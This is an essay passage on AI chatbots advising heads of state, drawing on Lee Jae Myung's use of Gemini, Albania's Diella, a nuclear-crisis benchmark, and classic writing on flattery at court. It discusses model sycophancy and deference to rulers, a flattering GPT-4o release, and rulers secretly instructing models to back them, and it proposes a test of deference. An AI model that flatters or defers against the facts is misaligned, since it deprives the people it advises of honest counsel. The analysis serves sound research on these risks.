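The fullest public case began on 20 October 2026, when the head of South Korea's new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency attended a cabinet meeting. Opposition politicians objected that the agency might one day have to investigate the president or his ministers. The next day President Lee Jae Myung replied on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". Gemini, Google's chatbot, had answered that keeping the agency's head out of cabinet would contradict the law that places the agency under the president's authority.

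His opponents then asked Gemini themselves. One reported a warning that attendance could make the agency look less independent, and another reported an answer that regular attendance was inappropriate. A third, Na Kyung-won, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question", according to The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026).

Gemini's two answers could both be correct, so they do not show that it flattered anyone. The president may have the legal authority to invite the agency's head, and doing so may still damage public trust. Lee's problem was closer to a weakness in Machiavelli's method, in which advisers speak only about what the prince asks. Lee asked about the law, where his case was strong, but his critics were mainly worried about trust.

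The tone of the answer is more suspicious. The text Lee published called his critics' argument "sophistry", according to *국정현안 ‘AI답변’ 근거 삼은 李대통령… 적절성 지적*, a report in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo on whether his use of AI was proper. A government lawyer might agree with the president on the law without insulting the other side. But the way a user words a question can prompt such language, so the insult alone doesn't show whether it came from the AI or from the wording of Lee's question.

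Lee said he had quoted Gemini to show that his critics were wrong on basic facts, not because he lacked the answer. He therefore had an opinion before he asked, which is when agreement is worth least. He used the answer to rebut people who disagreed with him, whereas Kristersson wanted a second opinion for himself. One opposition politician, quoted in another Segye Ilbo report, asked how short the president must be of aides who tell him bitter truths, and where they had all gone if only he and a chat window were left. That was a partisan jibe, and Lee's office does have advisers, whose use of generative AI it restricts for fear of leaks. But before he took office, Lee said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research and data analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*.

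### A minister with no ambitions

Albania went further than any of these governments, at least in name. In September 2025 its parliament approved a cabinet that included Diella, a chatbot with the face of a woman in traditional dress, as minister of state for artificial intelligence. Prime Minister Edi Rama wanted it to help keep corruption out of public contracts. In a recorded speech to parliament, Diella said it had no ambitions or personal interests.

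That is the best argument for an AI adviser, but Diella's first year showed its limits. The avatar may have no interests, but employees of the agency that built and runs it do. Prosecutors now accuse officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) adds that nothing so far suggests anyone used Diella for this. It also reports that a year after the appointment, Diella's role in tenders remained unclear and the officials in charge had only just drafted the technical specifications.

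Diella mostly helps citizens obtain documents, but it also speaks for the government. 24-ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that, in a video about a new system for central purchasing, Diella praised the reform and said it had felt valued when the prime minister asked it to appear. A human minister might have said the same out of ambition, but somebody in the government presumably approved Diella's script, so Rama's government was in effect praising itself.

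Albania has also planned 83 assistants for individual members of parliament, which would brief them on sessions they missed and suggest replies in debate. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* gives the end of 2026 as the target date. If the assistants work, they will advise politicians far more directly than Diella does.

### What the tests show

The largest recent test of AI advice to states concerns nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 76 of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state faces a crisis and the model must recommend one of five courses: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the name of the state, sometimes added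 sentences about the danger, and asked every question five times.

One model chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% of its answers and another in 23%, though all the models almost always avoided an actual strike. A ruler who wants hawkish advice can therefore pick a more hawkish model, as kings have long done with human advisers.

The models' answers were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same crisis question all matched only 43% of the time, and on 24% of the questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. This gives a ruler a new way to deceive himself. Suppose a chatbot advises against his plan in four conversations out of five. If he starts five conversations, he has a 67% chance of getting at least one answer he likes, and he can show that one to his cabinet.

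The advice depended on which state was asking. Averaged over the models, the nuclear options came up in 31% of answers for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. The models may be fitting their advice to each government's presumed wishes, or to its doctrine, as a good adviser would. When the state was China, a quarter of the answers in one sample mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Because states' doctrines differ, Jensen and colleagues refuse to call the differences in advice a bias.

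Three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often, by four to eight percentage points, when they were told in two added sentences that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. An official who wants a strike could exploit this by exaggerating the threat. But a real threat to survival is also a reason to consider stronger measures, so the shift is not clearly a fault.

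None of this measures flattery, though the researchers came close. They included an official's opinion in every question about arms control and about acquiring nuclear weapons. Asking the same questions without the opinion, or with the opposite one, could have shown whether the models deferred to officials, but the researchers were studying something else and didn't do this. They also have no answers from human experts, so nobody knows whether human advisers would have been steadier.

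Other simulations give mixed evidence on whether AI is warlike. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which five models all tended to escalate suddenly. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), the models mostly explained their choices in terms of de-escalation and cooperation, and their choices grew less like those of human players in later rounds. A model's peaceful explanation is poor evidence of peaceful advice, since even an invasion can be described as a defence.

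There is little public research on this. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 papers, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 that evaluated AI for statecraft. Seven of those used stand-ins for statecraft, such as the board game Diplomacy. Governments may have better tests that they keep secret, and they have reasons to hide both failures and successes. Even good public tests would be weak evidence of how a foreign minister's particular system would behave with the instructions and documents it is given.

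### What an AI has to gain or lose

A courtier flatters a king because the king can promote him, ruin him or kill him. An AI model has no career to advance or rivals to slander, and the king can't execute it. Machiavelli thought a ruler would lose respect if he let everyone speak frankly to him. An AI model can avoid this problem by telling the king in private, at any hour, that his plan is foolish, and it won't resent him if he shouts.

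A model can still flatter without a flatterer's motives, because training may reward agreement. A courtier's fear varies with the danger, so he may speak more boldly when the king is calm or when his own estates make him independent. A model that has learned to agree may do so even when the king would tolerate dissent.

The king also has more power over a model than over any minister. He can replace it for the price of a subscription, and no historian will record it. A Chinese emperor who killed a famous critic risked going down in history as a tyrant, which restrained some emperors. The king can also secretly instruct the model to support the government's position. That one line could make it as compliant as years of intimidation make the advisers at a court.

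A ruler can also commission a compliant adviser from the start. *PM Anwar Ibrahim Launches PMX.AI WhatsApp Chatbot* describes a chatbot launched by Malaysia's prime minister and trained on his speeches, writings, preferences and opinions so that it would respond as he does. Anwar built it to talk to the public, not to advise him, and there is nothing sinister in that. But it shows that a ruler can already have a chatbot that repeats his own views. If he consulted it, he might easily mistake those views for a second opinion.

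A model risks nothing by objecting, so its objections don't prove that it is sincere. When Wei Zheng refused to sign an edict, the emperor knew at least that he felt strongly enough to risk his post. A model risks no more by objecting to a massacre than by objecting to the wording of a decree. This loss matters less than it seems, because courage never showed that an adviser was right. To judge that, a king can check how often the model has been right before, and it can answer a thousand old questions in an afternoon.

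A model also has a second patron, the company that trained it. Courtiers sometimes took pensions from foreign kings, which gave their masters reason to distrust their advice. Similarly, a model might be frank on most subjects but not on a proposed tax on AI companies. Tavares (2025), in *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy*, warns European leaders that consumer chatbots make them depend on American companies that can see, and perhaps shape, their deliberations. He also mentions that OpenAI offered ChatGPT to the whole US federal workforce for a dollar a year. A company trying to win over a government has a reason to keep its product from annoying ministers, though there is no evidence that OpenAI acted on that reason.

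The second patron can also make frankness easier. Galen trusted only critics who kept away from great men's houses, and a company with a billion other customers doesn't need the favour of one small country's president. But the president may dislike that independence. Like the sultan choosing between an able vizier and a dependent one, he may prefer a weaker model that his own ministry controls to a better one that he can't command. Developers can also depend on rulers, and even a large developer can find that a powerful client has turned against it. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company went to court.

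### Three advisers, or one adviser three times?

A ruler who mistrusts one chatbot can ask three, but this helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three advisers are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently. All three will be right on 51.2% of questions and exactly two on another 38.4%, so the majority will be right 89.6% of the time. Three copies that are always wrong together will be right 80% of the time, the same as one.

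The copies are worse than useless if the king doesn't know they are copies. When three independent advisers agree, they are right 98.5% of the time, so a king would be sensible to act on their advice. The copies always agree, including the one time in five when they are all wrong.

Real chatbots are somewhere between these cases. A model may answer the same question differently in another conversation, which makes it look like a new adviser. But suppose it has a blind spot, so that it answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly in 95% of conversations and the other 20 correctly in only 20%. Its average accuracy is 80%. If the king asks each question three times and follows the majority answer, he corrects most of the model's occasional slips but not its blind spot, and his accuracy rises to only 81.5%.

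Flattery can also take away most of the benefit of consulting several independent advisers. Suppose the king tells all three his hunch, which is right 60% of the time, and each independently repeats it half the time instead of reporting honestly. The majority is then right 72.4% of the time, compared with 70% for one such adviser alone.

| Three answers from | Majority is right | All three agree | Right when all agree |
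|---|---|---|---|
| Independent advisers | 89.6% | 52% | 98.5% |
| One model with a blind spot, asked three times | 81.5% | 79% | 87% |
| Identical copies | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Independent advisers who know the king's hunch and repeat it half the time | 72.4% | 55% | 84% |

The figures are hypothetical and follow from the assumptions, but the danger is real. Pozniak and Sania warn that ministries and allies that buy from the same company may fail together. If the foreign ministry, the army and a friendly government each draft their assessment with the same model, the king receives the same opinion from all three.

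Buying models from different companies should help, but how much probably depends on the subject. When Jensen and colleagues compared their eight models in pairs, 27 of the 28 pairs gave clearly different patterns of answers on escalation. No pair did on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, because almost every answer was no. That answer may be right, but the models' agreement would not show a ruler that it is if they had all learned it from the same books and the same sort of training.

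### What the developers promise

Two large developers have written down how candid they want their models to be. Anthropic, in the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". OpenAI wrote in the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, that an assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time".

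The first of these resembles Plutarch's own advice to friends. The case of the king who wanted to conquer the kingdom beyond the mountains better shows how far the two companies want frankness to go. His general warned that the snow would stop him, his treasurer that he would regret winning, and his tutor that he should not want the war. Both documents plainly call for the general's warning, and they also call for the treasurer's, since each company wants its model to consider what a person is ultimately trying to achieve, raise a concern, and then respect the person's decision.

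Anthropic encourages the tutor's kind of frankness much less. It lists moralising to people who haven't asked for ethical guidance among the faults it wants Claude to avoid. Holding back is polite when someone wants help with a recipe, but it means that a king who asks only which pass to use may hear about the snow and the silver and nothing about the people he is going to kill. If he asks whether the war is right, he should get an honest answer.

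Anthropic wants Claude to refuse some requests, including requests to help anyone, even Anthropic, seize or keep power illegitimately. Plutarch's friend also refuses to take part in a crime. But a king loses the help of a general who refuses, while he can try another model if one refuses, so refusal by one company's model restrains him only if the others refuse too.

A written standard is also only a statement of intent. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery when the company released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users in April 2025. Anthropic notes that its constitution covers the models it offers to the general public, and that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A government with its own model should therefore ask which rules apply to that model.

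### A book that answers back

On the hopeful view, an AI adviser could be as frank as the books that Demetrius of Phalerum and Bacon recommended to kings, and could also help with the king's present problem. A language model has learned from an enormous number of books, and the king can ask it about the harvest, the treaty or the bridge. It can also point out which tyrant he most resembles, a comparison he would miss in a history book if he got bored and skipped the chapter.

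A chatbot's advice is more relevant to a ruler's situation than a book's, but it may be less independent. Plutarch's essay is the same for a vain reader and a modest one, while a chatbot composes its answer after the king has spoken, and his wording can change that answer. Lee and Na both consulted Gemini and came away with opposite lessons. If they had consulted the same law book, they could still have disagreed, but they would have been reading the same text.

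In an essay for Genealogies of Modernity that applies Machiavelli and Erasmus to AI, the historian Elizabeth Stice doubts that a machine can be wise. "Wisdom will only be found among humans," she writes. She reasons that people become wise by thinking under constraints that a machine has never had. People have bodies, will die, feel need and curiosity, and grow up in a culture they inherit. She concludes that the remedy for flattery is to educate people, as Erasmus wanted to educate princes, and that this will often mean doing without AI tools.

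Stice's argument resembles Isocrates' point that a king escapes the hardships and criticism that educate private citizens. In her view, an AI has escaped even more of them than a king has. A king and an AI adviser make an especially poor pair, because neither has had to live with the consequences of being wrong.

But she proves less than she claims. A model doesn't need a body to notice that an army can't cross a pass in October, and it may repeat something wise that a human wrote, as Bacon's books do. Her argument is strongest against an AI in the tutor's place. When an old man who has buried two sons tells the king that the war isn't worth its dead, he knows something from experience that a machine has only read about. Even so, the king might be better off hearing it from a machine than from no one.

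*Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 Foreign Affairs article by the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues that AI can make an autocrat's mistakes worse. Autocrats have always had trouble finding out what their subjects think, because frightened people don't tell them. Machine learning lets a ruler study his subjects' behaviour without asking them or holding an election. But the data come from the same frightened people, so the results present their silence as contentment.

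Suppose 400 of 1,000 villagers hate a new grain levy, but only one in four of those 400 dares to complain. The records then show 100 complaints, so a system that learns from them perfectly will estimate opposition at 10% instead of 40%. The ruler punishes some of the complainers. The next year only one in eight of the 400 speaks up, and the system reports that opposition has halved. Its estimates flatter the ruler because his subjects are afraid to complain, even though nobody trained it to please him and it would pass every test for flattery in Plutarch.

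Anwar's chatbot could have a mild version of this problem. His team plans to analyse the conversations to learn what the public thinks, but people reach the chatbot through WhatsApp accounts tied to their phone numbers. Malaysia holds contested elections, and Anwar has other ways to hear complaints. In a more repressive country, citizens might hesitate to tell a chatbot imitating their leader what they think of him.

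Farrell, Newman and Wallace published their article a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and they were thinking mainly of systems that classify and predict. A chatbot that has learned from writing from all over the world might tell an autocrat things that his censors have kept out of his newspapers, but he would have to use one he doesn't control. China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023. Its leaders could presumably order an uncensored version for themselves, but someone would have to propose it and explain what the ordinary version leaves out.

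### Which old remedies still work?

A ruler who consults an AI can follow Bacon's advice to hide what he thinks, and can also hide who he is, which he couldn't do with a courtier. A prime minister can have an aide describe the problem without naming her or her country, so that the model can't infer her wishes from the news. This makes the answer less relevant, since the right advice may depend on her country's treaties and weapons. To get advice that is both frank and relevant, she can ask once anonymously and once with the details, then look for objections that appear only in the anonymous answer.

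A ruler can also give an AI adviser standing permission to criticise, as she would an appointed human critic. In both cases she should ask for the most serious objection, if there is one, and let the adviser report that it has found none.

Remedies for flattery that rely on fear or shame don't work on an AI model, and a ruler can't test a model by losing power and seeing whether it stays. A model also can't resign, so the public can't learn from its resignation that the government has ignored a warning. The country still needs human officials who can resign, and who will keep objecting even when the ruler replies that she asked Gemini.

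The protected office is the remedy that most needs rebuilding. A model can't protect itself from the person who writes its instructions, so somebody else has to control those instructions, or at least be able to read them. An auditor who answers to parliament could hold the instructions, run the tests and keep records of the conversations. Tang court historians were supposed to withhold their notes from the emperor for the same reason. The ruler would lose some of the privacy that makes an AI's criticism easy to bear, and she might ask fewer awkward questions if she expected to read them in a newspaper. But without a record, she can always deny that the AI warned her. Albania's opposition has already asked the Constitutional Court who answers for Diella's decisions.

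A ruler with an AI adviser would also still need Nizam al-Mulk's informants. If a steward records a half-empty granary as full, every model that relies on his ledger will be wrong about the grain, however frank it is.

### A test of deference

Researchers could find out whether a model defers to rulers by adapting the test that Jensen and colleagues nearly ran. They would write, say, 200 plans for a government, each with a known flaw, such as relying on a mountain pass that closes in October or on garrisons that cost more than the new taxes bring in. They would then vary only who asks about the plan and what opinion she states. In one version, a student asks what is wrong with it. In the other three, a prime minister asks, either giving no opinion, saying that she has set her heart on the plan, or saying that she has begun to doubt it. The facts stay the same, so a good adviser has no reason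 to mention the flaw in one version and not in another.

If the model points out the snow to 90 students in 100 but to only 60 in 100 prime ministers who want their war, it has failed, and the gap shows by how much. If it warns the undecided prime minister as often as the student, but warns the determined one less often, it defers to her wishes and not to her rank. The researchers should reply "I don't agree" once, since an objection that the model drops as soon as it is challenged is of little use. They should repeat every question several times, and run the whole test again with the instructions the government has given its model. Finally, they should put the same plans to human officials for comparison. A model that fails to warn 30 prime ministers in 100 would still be doing better than civil servants who fail to warn 50.

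Researchers can't check the tutor's objection against a known correct answer, but they can borrow Plutarch's way of testing praise. They can describe an unprovoked conquest to a model twice, once as the ruler's own plan and once as her neighbour's, and compare the verdicts. If the model calls the neighbour's war a crime but the ruler's a difficult strategic choice, it is favouring the ruler because she is its client.
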